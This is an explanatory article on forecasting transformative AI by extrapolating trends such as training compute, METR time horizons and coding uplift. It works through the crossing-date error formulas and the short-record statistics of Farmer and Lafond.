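# Steady trends and close indicators in forecasting transformative AI

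## The measured quantities between training compute and transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. For decades, people have tried to predict when it or human-level machines will arrive. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec expected human-level machines by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Also in 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil chose 2029, and he has kept to it. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, describes both cases in its *AI Futures Model* (2025).

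Forecasters now have far more data, of two kinds. Some quantities have long, regular records. For example, the computing power used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI. Forecasters can extend that trend with some confidence, but nobody knows how much computing power transformative AI requires. Other quantities are more direct indicators of transformative AI, such as how much AI speeds up the work of the engineers who build it. Forecasters can say roughly what level of speed-up would matter, but they have trouble measuring the current level. With either kind of data, they extend the trend until it reaches a threshold, the value taken to mark the arrival of transformative AI, and read off the date.

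### Why no trend leads straight to transformative AI

Karnofsky's *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (2021) compares forecasting transformative AI with easier forecasting problems. Forecasters can estimate when world population will reach 10 billion by extrapolating population itself, because demographers can estimate it directly and its trend is long. Election forecasters have less to extrapolate, but everybody agrees when the vote takes place and that better polling means a better chance of winning. Transformative AI has no comparable trend, agreed date or agreed indicator. Nobody publishes a yearly figure for how transformative AI is, or how strange the world has become, that forecasters could extrapolate to estimate when transformative AI will arrive.

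To get around this, Karnofsky looked for an underlying quantity that changes regularly and argued that transformative AI becomes likely once that quantity passes a certain point. Water at 150°F shows no bubbles, but someone who has watched it warm from 70°F and knows that it boils at 212°F can predict that it will boil. In January 2020, few hospitals were full of COVID-19 patients, but case counts were growing exponentially, and some people used that trend to predict the emergency.

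Forecasting transformative AI from trends is harder than the water analogy suggests, because no one knows the AI equivalent of the boiling point. Every trend-based method has to deal with that gap.

The obvious underlying quantity to measure is how capable AI systems are. Karnofsky did not expect AI to pass a 4th-grade science exam, then a 5th-grade one, and so on up to Nobel-level research at a steady pace, though he thought this would be convenient, almost "polite". Computers played superhuman chess in 1997, long before any could reliably tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats. He also imagined AI that could do whatever a person can do in one second, then in ten seconds, and thought such a progression might be confusing to forecast from. A similar progression is now among the most cited measurements in the field, and forecasters still disagree about which point on it matters.

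Surveying experts does not avoid the difficulty. In the 2017 survey that Karnofsky considered the best available, the median date was about 2061 for machines outdoing humans at every task and about 2138 for machines being able to take over every occupation. These are nearly the same event, and he concluded that the respondents had not thought very hard about it. The AI Futures Project found the same pattern in a 2023 survey, with medians of 2047 and 2116.

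### The outcomes that forecasters try to date

Transformative AI is defined by its consequences, which makes it hard to test for. Karnofsky therefore focused on a capability he called PASTA, meaning AI that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological progress.

The AI Futures Project uses narrower milestones, set inside a single company. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that a leading lab would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work. The group's 2025 model defines it more exactly as an AI that, placed in a present-day lab and given 5% of its computing power, could replace all the human coders and keep the project moving as fast as they would without any AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher must also replace the human researchers, matching the best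 of them in "research taste" (the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results) on 1% of the lab's computing power. A lab could reach either milestone while most of the world's work went on as before, so a forecaster who has predicted a date for the Automated Coder still has to estimate how much later transformative AI would arrive.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. The speed of takeoff is a separate question from when it happens. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, who helped build the AI Futures Model, gave a 30% chance that less than a year would pass between the Automated Coder and superintelligence, and a 60% chance that less than three years would. Superintelligence here means AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional. In the model's simulations, takeoff tends to be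 faster when AI arrives earlier. Lifland's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo was not sure this is right, because if AI arrives late, vast amounts of computing power will have accumulated, which might make takeoff extremely fast.

The same quantity can matter for one of these questions and hardly at all for the other. The 2025 model relies on the length of tasks that AI can complete to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. After that point, it no longer uses task length, and its results depend mainly on research taste and computing power for experiments. The dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, as the AI Futures Project made explicit in August 2026, so a deliberate slowdown would make the real dates later.

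### The order of the quantities

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives a simplified account of how AI is made. A lab builds a large computer, uses it to pretrain a model on a very large amount of data, and then applies further training and prompting to draw out what the model can do. Forecasters follow the same order and extend it to the lab's own research and the economy.

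Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). More of it lets a lab train a larger model on more data. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, so if a new method reaches the same ability with half the operations, effective compute doubles for the same training compute. The AI Futures Project points out that "the same ability" presupposes a measure of ability. Effective compute therefore has no definite value until the forecaster chooses such a measure from the quantities closer to transformative AI.

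More effective compute lowers pretraining loss, also reported as log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen, before any later training. A model that predicts better has generally gained more abilities that later training can draw out. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code.

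A capability index scores the finished model, so it reflects the results of both stages. Epoch AI combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times people on a set of tasks and then has models attempt the same ones, as IEEE Spectrum describes. The index comes before the time horizon largely by convention, since both describe the same finished model. The order has some basis, though, because a long task consists of many short steps, and a model that fails fewer of them gets further.

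Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. It is only weakly linked to time horizon, the length of task an AI can finish unaided, though an AI that can finish longer tasks should save an engineer more time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (late 2026), Naam used data on OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI to argue that AI manages far shorter tasks in real research work than on benchmarks, and that the gap is growing.

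AI-attributable acceleration is the factor by which AI's contribution to research speeds up overall AI progress. It is smaller than the gain in coding because researchers also do other work and experiments need chips. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, worked through an example using Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, a standard economic model implies about 2.8 times (the square root of eight) the research output per person. Under one estimate of how much progress depends on labour versus computing power, this would speed up research as a whole by a factor of about 1.8.

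Faster research feeds back into the start of this chain, because it produces better algorithms, which increase effective compute. OpenAI's loss curve steepened sharply in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, so the feedback is probably still weak.

AI revenue is what customers pay AI companies. It can rise with capability even if research does not accelerate, so it is a side branch from the capability index. The AI Futures Project finds that the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points so far. Economic output is the value of everything the economy produces. AI raises it once firms have reorganised enough work around the systems they pay for, and a large enough rise would itself be the transformation.

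### Stability, closeness and lead time

The stability of a trend depends on how long the record is, how tightly the points fit the curve, and how accurate past extrapolations were. The AI Futures Project mentions a rule of thumb that a trend can be expected to last about as long again as it already has. The rule is crude. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the training compute of notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Another sixteen years of that growth would multiply it by about twenty billion, which no budget could cover. The rule does at least help rank trends, since it implies that a trend with a nine-month record deserves much less trust than one with a sixteen-year record.

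A quantity is close to an outcome if knowing its value leaves little guesswork about the outcome. Many uncertain steps separate training compute from transformative AI, but few separate coding uplift from the Automated Coder. The growth rates below come from the latest figures in each source. The loss figures come from *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the data that OpenAI released.

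| Quantity | Length of record | Recent growth | What a forecaster must still guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Notable models since 2010; frontier language models since 2020 | 5× a year (Epoch AI, November 2026) | How much compute the outcome takes |
| Effective compute | As for training compute, with an estimated algorithmic part | Faster than training compute; the rate depends on the ability measure chosen | The same requirement, and how to count algorithmic gains |
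| Pretraining loss | 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 (2022) | Falling 0.156 a year since February 2026, 0.022 a year before (Cotra and colleagues, November 2026) | Which abilities appear at which loss, and what later training adds |
| Capability index (ECI) | Since 2023 | 14 points a year since September 2024 (Epoch AI, November 2026) | Which score marks the outcome, and how far test results carry over to real work |
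| Time horizon | Models since 2019 | Doubling in about 4 months recently (AI Futures Project, December 2025) | What task length is enough, and at what success rate |
| Coding uplift | A few surveys and trials since 2025 | Uplift minus 1 doubling in 5 months, a judgement (AI Futures Project, August 2026) | Today's level, and how faster coding becomes faster research |
| AI-attributable acceleration | Isolated estimates | No rate; "well short of" 2× at Anthropic in April 2026 (quoted by Kwa, July 2026) | Today's level, and whether the loop strengthens itself |
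| AI revenue | Several years | About 4.1× a year for frontier companies (AI Futures Project, December 2025) | What revenue marks the outcome, and when growth levels off |
| Economic output | Many decades | Roughly 3% a year worldwide, a long-run average | When, if ever, AI pushes growth off this path |

Training compute grows steadily but is a distant indicator of transformative AI, whereas coding uplift is a close indicator without a steady trend. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate than time horizon, "if only we had the data". By August 2026 his group was still giving it the most weight of three methods, because the level that corresponds to an Automated Coder, which he puts at 20×, is clearer than for the others. For time horizon, he had been unsure whether one month at 80% success would be enough or it would take a hundred years.

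The data on uplift were still not good. Estimates from surveys of Anthropic's staff rose from 1.25× to 4× in seven months, but the two figures are hard to compare because the first is a median among thirty of the heaviest users of its coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04× to 1.2×, which METR thought was too low.

Pretraining loss is currently neither a very steady trend nor a very close indicator of transformative AI. Its slope became seven times steeper within the recorded data. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but says he does not know what they will be.

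World output is a poor basis for forecasting transformative AI, although its record is long and smooth and inferring a transformed world from explosive growth takes hardly any guesswork. The problem is that output changes with the outcome rather than before it. Extrapolating growth of 3% a year never predicts a transformation, and by the time growth leaves that trend, the transformation has begun. Karnofsky makes a similar point about the climate, where someone who only extended the recent rise in temperature would probably miss the extremes that climatologists forecast for 2100 by starting from greenhouse gas emissions.

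Lead time depends on the outcome being forecast. Coding uplift rises well before AI transforms the economy, but an Automated Coder is little more than a very high value of uplift, so the warning lasts only as long as the climb from today's level. Lead time also depends on when outsiders see the measurements. Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks* summarises the views of Ajeya Cotra of METR, who points out that companies usually publish benchmark scores when they release a model. A lab could hold back a much stronger system, and takeoff could be under way before the public saw any sign of it. She would like labs to report their best internal scores on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months. She also wants to know what share of their code changes AI has both mostly written and mostly reviewed. As an example of the delay, the bend in OpenAI's loss curve dates from February 2026, but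 the company published the data in November.

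## How a trend becomes a date and where the error enters

To turn one of these quantities into a date, a forecaster needs its present value, its growth rate and a threshold. The crossing date is when the extrapolated trend reaches the threshold. Any of the three numbers may be wrong, and a short calculation gives the resulting error in the crossing date.

### The formula

Suppose that a quantity equals x today and grows exponentially at rate g, so that after t years it equals x·e^(gt), where e is about 2.718. Training compute that grows fivefold a year has g = ln 5, or about 1.61 (ln is the natural logarithm). If X is the threshold, the quantity reaches it after T years, when x·e^(gT) = X. Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for T gives

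T = (ln X − ln x) / g

Only the ratio of the threshold to the present value matters, so a forecaster can do the same calculation by counting doublings. A threshold eight times the present value is three doublings away. At one doubling every four months, the trend reaches it in a year.

If the true threshold is higher than the forecaster believes, the crossing comes later by the difference in ln X divided by g. Overestimating the present value delays the crossing in the same way. An error in the growth rate stretches or shrinks the whole wait. If true growth is 10% slower than the estimate, the wait is about 10% longer, which means an extra month on a ten-month forecast and an extra year on a ten-year one. If these errors are small and independent of one another, squaring and averaging them gives the variance of the crossing date, meaning its average squared error:

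Var(T) ≈ [Var(ln X) + Var(ln x) + T² × Var(g)] / g²

Var(ln X) reflects uncertainty about the threshold, which is the main source of error for distant quantities such as training compute. Var(ln x) reflects uncertainty about the quantity's current value, and T² × Var(g) reflects uncertainty about its growth rate. These two terms account for most of the error for close quantities such as coding uplift. Because of the factor T², uncertainty about growth adds little error when the threshold is a few months away, but it can dominate a long forecast.

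The faster a trend grows, the less an error in the threshold shifts the forecast date. At fivefold growth a year, a threshold ten times higher delays the crossing by 1.4 years. At 3% a year, roughly the long-run growth of world output, it would delay the crossing by 78 years. The calculation needs no logarithms for the Epoch Capabilities Index, because the index's frontier rises by a fixed number of points a year. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports, ten points of uncertainty about the threshold score become about nine months of uncertainty about the date.

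Errors in the present value and the growth rate are often large, and they are often correlated because forecasters usually estimate both from the same data. If the newest models score too high by chance, the fitted line ends too high and rises too steeply, and both mistakes make the date too early. The true variance is then larger than the formula gives. Large uncertainty about growth, even if symmetric, also produces a long tail of late dates, because growth at half the expected rate doubles the wait, while growth at one and a half times the expected rate cuts it by only a third. The AI Futures Project expects such a tail in its own forecasts for another reason. It projects that growth in computing power and research staff will slow over time.

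### Training compute

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models grows fivefold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×. At the central rate, each additional factor of ten in the compute requirement delays the forecast date by ln 10 / ln 5, or 1.43 years. The delay is 1.66 years at 4× growth and 1.29 years at 6×, so uncertainty about the growth rate has little effect on how far an error in the requirement shifts the date.

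Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster thinks transformative AI needs 1,000 times the compute of the largest training run so far. The trend reaches that level in 4.3 years, and Epoch AI's interval for growth moves the date only between 3.9 and 5.0 years. But suppose the forecaster's guess at the requirement has a standard deviation (a typical error) of a factor of 100. This alone gives the date a standard deviation of 2.9 years. The total hardly changes if the estimate of the largest run so far is also off by a factor of 1.5 and growth is as uncertain as Epoch AI's interval implies, because about 98% of the variance comes from the requirement. Another decade of measuring training runs would barely improve this forecast unless it also taught the forecaster something about the requirement.

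### Time horizon

In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. The AI Futures Project explained that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The threefold cut removes 1.58 doublings, which shortens the forecast by 6.3 months if the time horizon doubles every four months.

He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which shortens any wait by 27%. His earlier median for the Automated Coder was late 2029, almost four years away when he gave it, so by the simple formula this revision moves the date about a year earlier, twice as far as the change in the threshold does. His published median moved about a year and a half earlier, to mid-2028. The two changes add up to about that much, although the group's full model is not a plain exponential and the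 agreement is partly luck.

In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland explained his disagreement with Kokotajlo by changing Kokotajlo's inputs to the full model one at a time. Lengthening the doubling time from 4 to 4.5 months moved the Automated Coder from June to October 2028. Raising the required horizon from Kokotajlo's 1 year to Lifland's 125 years then moved it to December 2029. Lifland thinks an Automated Coder needs higher reliability than Kokotajlo does, and that the work it must take over is longer, partly because they have different ways of counting time for tasks that many people do in parallel. A 125-fold increase is about seven doublings, which would take 31 months at a steady 4.5 months each. In the model it took only 14 months, because growth speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. So a large disagreement about the threshold can have little effect on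 the date if growth accelerates, but the forecast then depends on that acceleration.

Forecasters are also unsure how long today's time horizons are. METR (2026) put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The ends of that interval differ by a factor of 11, or 3.5 doublings, so the dates forecast from this model alone would span 14 months. Fitting a line through many models reduces this uncertainty because errors specific to individual models partly cancel.

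Errors common to all models do not cancel, but their effect on the date may be tolerable. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten because METR does not allow for how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Such an error changes every model's horizon by a similar factor without changing the growth rate, and the paper estimates that it shifts timelines by no more than about a year. The formula gives a similar result, since a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at four months per doubling.

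The same analysis gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. Over seven doublings, that interval puts the crossing 26 to 36 months away. The interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the human completion times as exact. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable timing for 29% of its 228 tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

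Changing the tests can also change the estimated growth rate. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite and new software for running it, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lower estimates for the older models and higher ones for the newer models made the trend line steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over seven doublings, the difference is almost eight months.

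### Coding uplift

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a simple forecast with three inputs. It extrapolates uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives engineers no help. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2×, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and a threshold of 20× for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder at about May 2028.

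The table changes one of his inputs at a time.

| Inputs | Growth needed in uplift minus 1 | Doublings | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 1 to 19 | 4.25 | 21 months |
| Threshold of 32× | 1 to 31 | 4.95 | 25 months |
| Present uplift of 1.04× | 0.04 to 19 | 8.89 | 44 months |
| Present uplift of 4× | 3 to 19 | 2.66 | 13 months |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 1 to 19 | 4.25 | 15 months |

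The alternative inputs are not equally plausible. The 32× threshold is the median in the group's full model. Kokotajlo thinks the true figure is a little lower, because the full model ignores the possibility that AI could be worth using for some coding tasks even if it does them less efficiently than people. He treats METR's 1.04× as roughly a lower bound. The 4× figure is the later of the two Anthropic survey figures.

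Even so, uncertainty about the present value matters most. Raising the threshold by more than half adds less than four months to the wait, but moving between the lowest and highest estimates of today's uplift changes it by 31 months. Low estimates lengthen the wait so much because AI's contribution is the uplift minus 1. Uplifts of 1.04× and 2× are within a factor of two of each other, but AI's contribution is 25 times smaller in the first case, and the trend takes almost five more doublings to make that up.

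As a rough estimate, suppose the typical error is a factor of 1.6 in the threshold and a factor of 3 in today's uplift minus 1, and that the doubling time could easily be anywhere from four to seven months. The date then has a standard deviation of about ten months, with 12% of the variance coming from the threshold, 58% from today's uplift and 30% from the doubling time. The standard deviation for training compute is 2.9 years, which is larger partly because transformative AI is a later milestone than the Automated Coder.

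Kokotajlo based his five-month doubling time on the Anthropic survey figures, which imply a doubling about every two months if taken at face value. He lengthened this to 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos Preview was ahead of the company's long-term capability trend, and then to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who both had a sense that growth was slower. He accepts that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate the help they get, but points out that a constant bias would not distort the growth rate. In the formula, a constant bias changes ln x but not g. His argument is weaker if the bias changed between the surveys, which could easily have happened because the two are hard to compare.

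### What a short record costs

Statisticians have a standard way to calculate how much a short record should widen a forecast. In a random walk with drift, the logarithm of a quantity changes each period by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so a bad year is not made up later. A forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m changes and projects it τ periods ahead. The variance of the forecast error is then

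K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of a single shock. The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks, which add up period by period even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the drift. An average of m noisy changes has variance K²/m, and projecting it τ periods ahead multiplies the error by τ and the variance by τ². This is the equivalent of T² × Var(g) in the crossing-date formula.

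The two sources of error are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the record. For longer forecasts, the error from misjudging the drift is larger. A forecast twenty years ahead has a variance of 100 K² if it is based on five yearly changes, and 45 K² if it is based on sixteen.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this on technology costs. They collected yearly unit costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals, milk and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. From each possible past date, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast every later year in the data. This gave 8,212 forecasts, of which they used the 6,391 that reached no more than twenty years ahead. Some technologies' costs are far more erratic than others', so they divided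 each error by the technology's own recent noise before pooling them.

The average squared error grew almost exactly in proportion to τ + τ²/m, where τ is the forecast's length and m is the length of the record, but it was about twice what independent shocks would produce, apparently because good years tend to follow good years. Farmer and Lafond added a single parameter for this, and a value of 0.63 matched the errors across all twenty forecast lengths. They chose the value to fit those errors, so the match is less impressive than it looks. Averaging direct estimates from the individual technologies gave only about 0.25, which their tests rejected. The errors kept shrinking as they raised m from 4 to 16, the longest record for which they had enough data to report.

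The sample makes trend extrapolation look somewhat more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. This excluded nuclear power, whose costs rose, and crude oil, which had no downward trend. There was also some sign that progress more than eleven years ahead was slightly slower than forecast.

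Their solar panel example resembles a crossing-date problem. Solar module prices had fallen by about 10% a year over 33 years. If an imaginary rival cost a third as much in 2013 and its price had no trend, solar would have even odds of being cheaper after ln 3 / 0.10, or 11 years. Making the rival's price more erratic widens the forecast but does not move the even-odds date. The forecast is wide even if the rival's price is steady. With a 33-year record, their formula still gives a standard deviation of 0.77 in the logarithm of solar's price eleven years ahead, or almost eight years of progress.

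Faster growth may not reduce the error in the crossing date as much as the formula suggests, because Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also noisier, with a yearly shock of about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement. If AI trends followed the same pattern, the noise would grow along with g, and a four-year forecast from six years of data would be uncertain by about two years however fast the trend. Faster growth would still reduce the error that comes from an uncertain threshold. Applying the pattern to AI is a guess, though, because training compute grows almost twice as fast on this measure as DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in the sample, improved.

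For coding uplift, the two Anthropic surveys give only one change, so m is 1. One change is enough to calculate a growth rate but not K, which requires at least two. Any range that Kokotajlo or Lifland puts around the doubling time therefore has to come from their judgement.

### When the growth rate changes on the way

The crossing-date formula holds only if the quantity keeps growing at the same rate g until it reaches the threshold. If g varies, T is the time at which the growth accumulated since today equals ln X − ln x. Suppose a threshold is four years away at the current rate, and the growth rate halves after two years. The second half of the distance then takes four years instead of two, so the crossing comes after six years.

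Past data may not show what growth depends on. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared two ways of forecasting the costs of 51 products. One extended the cost trend over time, and the other assumed that cost falls by a constant factor whenever cumulative production doubles. The two did about equally well because production had usually grown at a steady exponential rate. Their forecasts differ only when production speeds up or slows down, and the forecaster needs to have chosen the right method before that happens.

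Time horizons and computing power have both grown at steady rates since 2019. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assumed that the time horizon depends on effective compute and that better algorithms come mainly from running experiments, which also takes computing power. Under these assumptions, halving the growth of a lab's research compute would halve the growth of its time horizon. As a check, they looked at two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose models differ in size but not in training methods. A single slope relating compute to time horizon explained about 91% of the variation within the families, though the relation flattened somewhat for the largest models.

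They then replaced steady growth with OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. The projected date for a one-month horizon at 50% success moved from 2029 to 2033, and the date at 80% success came seven years later than under steady growth. Higher thresholds are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. The researchers treat the scenario as mainly illustrative. It also assumes that AI cannot speed up research enough to make up for scarce chips, and many forecasts of fast takeoff depend on AI doing so.

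In the AI Futures Project's full model, the growth rate moves the other way. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, and the group sets its ceiling above 100%. As a result, AI eventually does all of them, and the doubling time of uplift minus 1 shortens as the Automated Coder gets close. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, people would always do some important coding tasks better than AI. The group considers that unrealistic, but if it were true, the Automated Coder might never arrive, even though the simple formula would still give a date.

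Equal steps in a quantity may also not be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's results for 26 AI models and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes people. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially so far. But progress across that easy stretch is a poor guide to how fast models will get from hours to months, and METR's plot stops in May 2026. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* concludes that the data fit several growth curves. Those curves nearly coincide over the years already measured but reach a one-year horizon at different dates, and the variance formula does not include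 the error from choosing the wrong curve.

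## Training compute and the unknown requirement

Most of the evidence on training compute comes from Epoch AI, whose researchers estimate how many operations it took to train each "notable" model. A model is notable if its paper has more than 1,000 citations, it set a record on a well-known benchmark, it has historical importance, or it runs in a widely used product.

### The record

In 2022, Epoch AI found that the compute used to train notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. In May 2024, it repeated the analysis with three times as many estimates and got 4.1× a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7× to 4.6×. Growth since the first analysis was 4.4× a year, which is consistent with the longer trend, but the interval was 1.5× to 11.8× because two years of data are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

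Growth has been less steady among the largest models. Training compute for models that ranked in the top ten by compute when they came out grew 5.3× a year on average, but a line with a bend around 2018 fits much better than a straight one, with growth of about 4.2× a year after the bend. That figure leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers recent growth to 3.3×. Growth for the largest language models also slowed sharply, to about 5× a year, when they caught up with the largest models of other kinds in mid-2020.

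A simple check is to start from the roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and project growth of four to five times a year.

| Model | Release | Projection from GPT-3 (FLOP) | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1 to 3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 4 to 8 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 4 to 11 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |

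The first two rows are weak evidence, because Epoch AI chose the growth rate when both models already existed. Grok 4 is a fairer test, since it came out a year after the analysis. A forecaster with only pre-GPT-3 data would have done worse. Training compute had grown 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for the largest ones, which would have put GPT-4 between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The true figure lies inside that range, but the range covers about 16 months of growth at 5× a year.

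The recent data points are also less certain than they look, because companies now publish little about training. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP to train, based on a remark that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". It labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 "speculative". A threefold error in one model's estimate equals eight months of growth at the trend rate, and such errors will not cancel out if outsiders misjudge every recent model in the same direction.

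### Why the growth has been regular, and what could bend it

Training compute is the product of the speed of each chip, the number of chips and the length of the run. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 these have grown 1.41×, 1.69× and 1.53× a year. Together they give 3.6×, below the 4.2× from measuring compute directly, because many models lack a figure for one of the three. Each part grows fairly smoothly. Chipmakers release new generations at regular intervals, and companies expand their clusters in steps they can pay for and build.

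Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4× a year since 2016, counting staff, energy and the price of chips spread over their useful life. Epoch AI now puts the growth in cost at 3.5× a year, and says that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Multiplying these last two rates gives 5.2×, close to the observed fivefold growth in compute, and spending accounts for about three-quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If costs keep growing 3.5× a year, a training run that costs $500 million today would cost about $260 billion in five years.

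Training time will probably stop growing before then. Epoch AI argues on economic grounds that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects training runs for the largest language models to reach that length around 2027. If nothing replaced the lost growth, training compute would grow about 3.6× a year instead of 5×, and each tenfold increase would take 1.8 years instead of 1.4. Companies could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

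The supply of chips would eventually limit the largest training runs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023. The computing power used by the largest runs has grown faster than that, so their share of the world's supply must have been rising, which cannot continue forever. OpenAI and Anthropic have outgrown the market because most AI chips still belong to others, but Epoch AI expects them to stop outgrowing it within a few years. Growth at the top labs would then depend on total chip production, which would be hard to speed up because the industry already invests nearly $1 trillion a year.

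If training compute grows fivefold a year for two more years and then slows to 2.5-fold a year, a thousandfold increase would take 6.0 years instead of 4.3. That delay matters, but it is small compared with the effect of not knowing whether the requirement is a thousand or a million times today's compute.

Limits on power and construction cause shorter interruptions. The largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and a site that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build. Epoch AI expects nobody to open a data centre much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, after which capacity should return to its trend. A year without growth could therefore be weak evidence that the trend has ended, but forecasters will have to interpret it before they know whether growth will resume.

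### A flagship model that fell below the trend

GPT-5 shows that a company may choose not to use all the compute it could. Each major GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last. Continuing that pattern would have taken about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining for GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Extra pretraining had become a less efficient way to improve a model than the reinforcement learning that follows it.

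GPT-5 was nevertheless the more capable model. Epoch AI's trend for the whole field held, partly because xAI and others kept building larger runs. But anyone who had used OpenAI's training compute to forecast its capabilities would have predicted a decline.

### Effective compute and the choice of a yardstick

Forecasters use effective compute to compare models whose algorithms differ in efficiency. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-5 took half as many operations to train as GPT-4.5 but performed as well as GPT-4.5 would have with ten times as many. GPT-5's algorithms would then be twenty times as efficient as GPT-4.5's, and its effective compute would be ten times as large.

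These figures depend on the test the forecaster chooses. GPT-5 might look equivalent to a far larger version of GPT-4.5 on difficult coding problems, but to a smaller version on obscure facts, which models learn mainly from pretraining on a huge amount of text.

The published estimates vary accordingly. Hernandez and Brown, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), retrained six leading image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched the accuracy the AlexNet network reached in 2012. The newest needed about 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet had. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found faster progress on the same image dataset. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) looked mostly at older problems outside machine learning. Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses Epoch AI's figure of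 3× a year for frontier AI.

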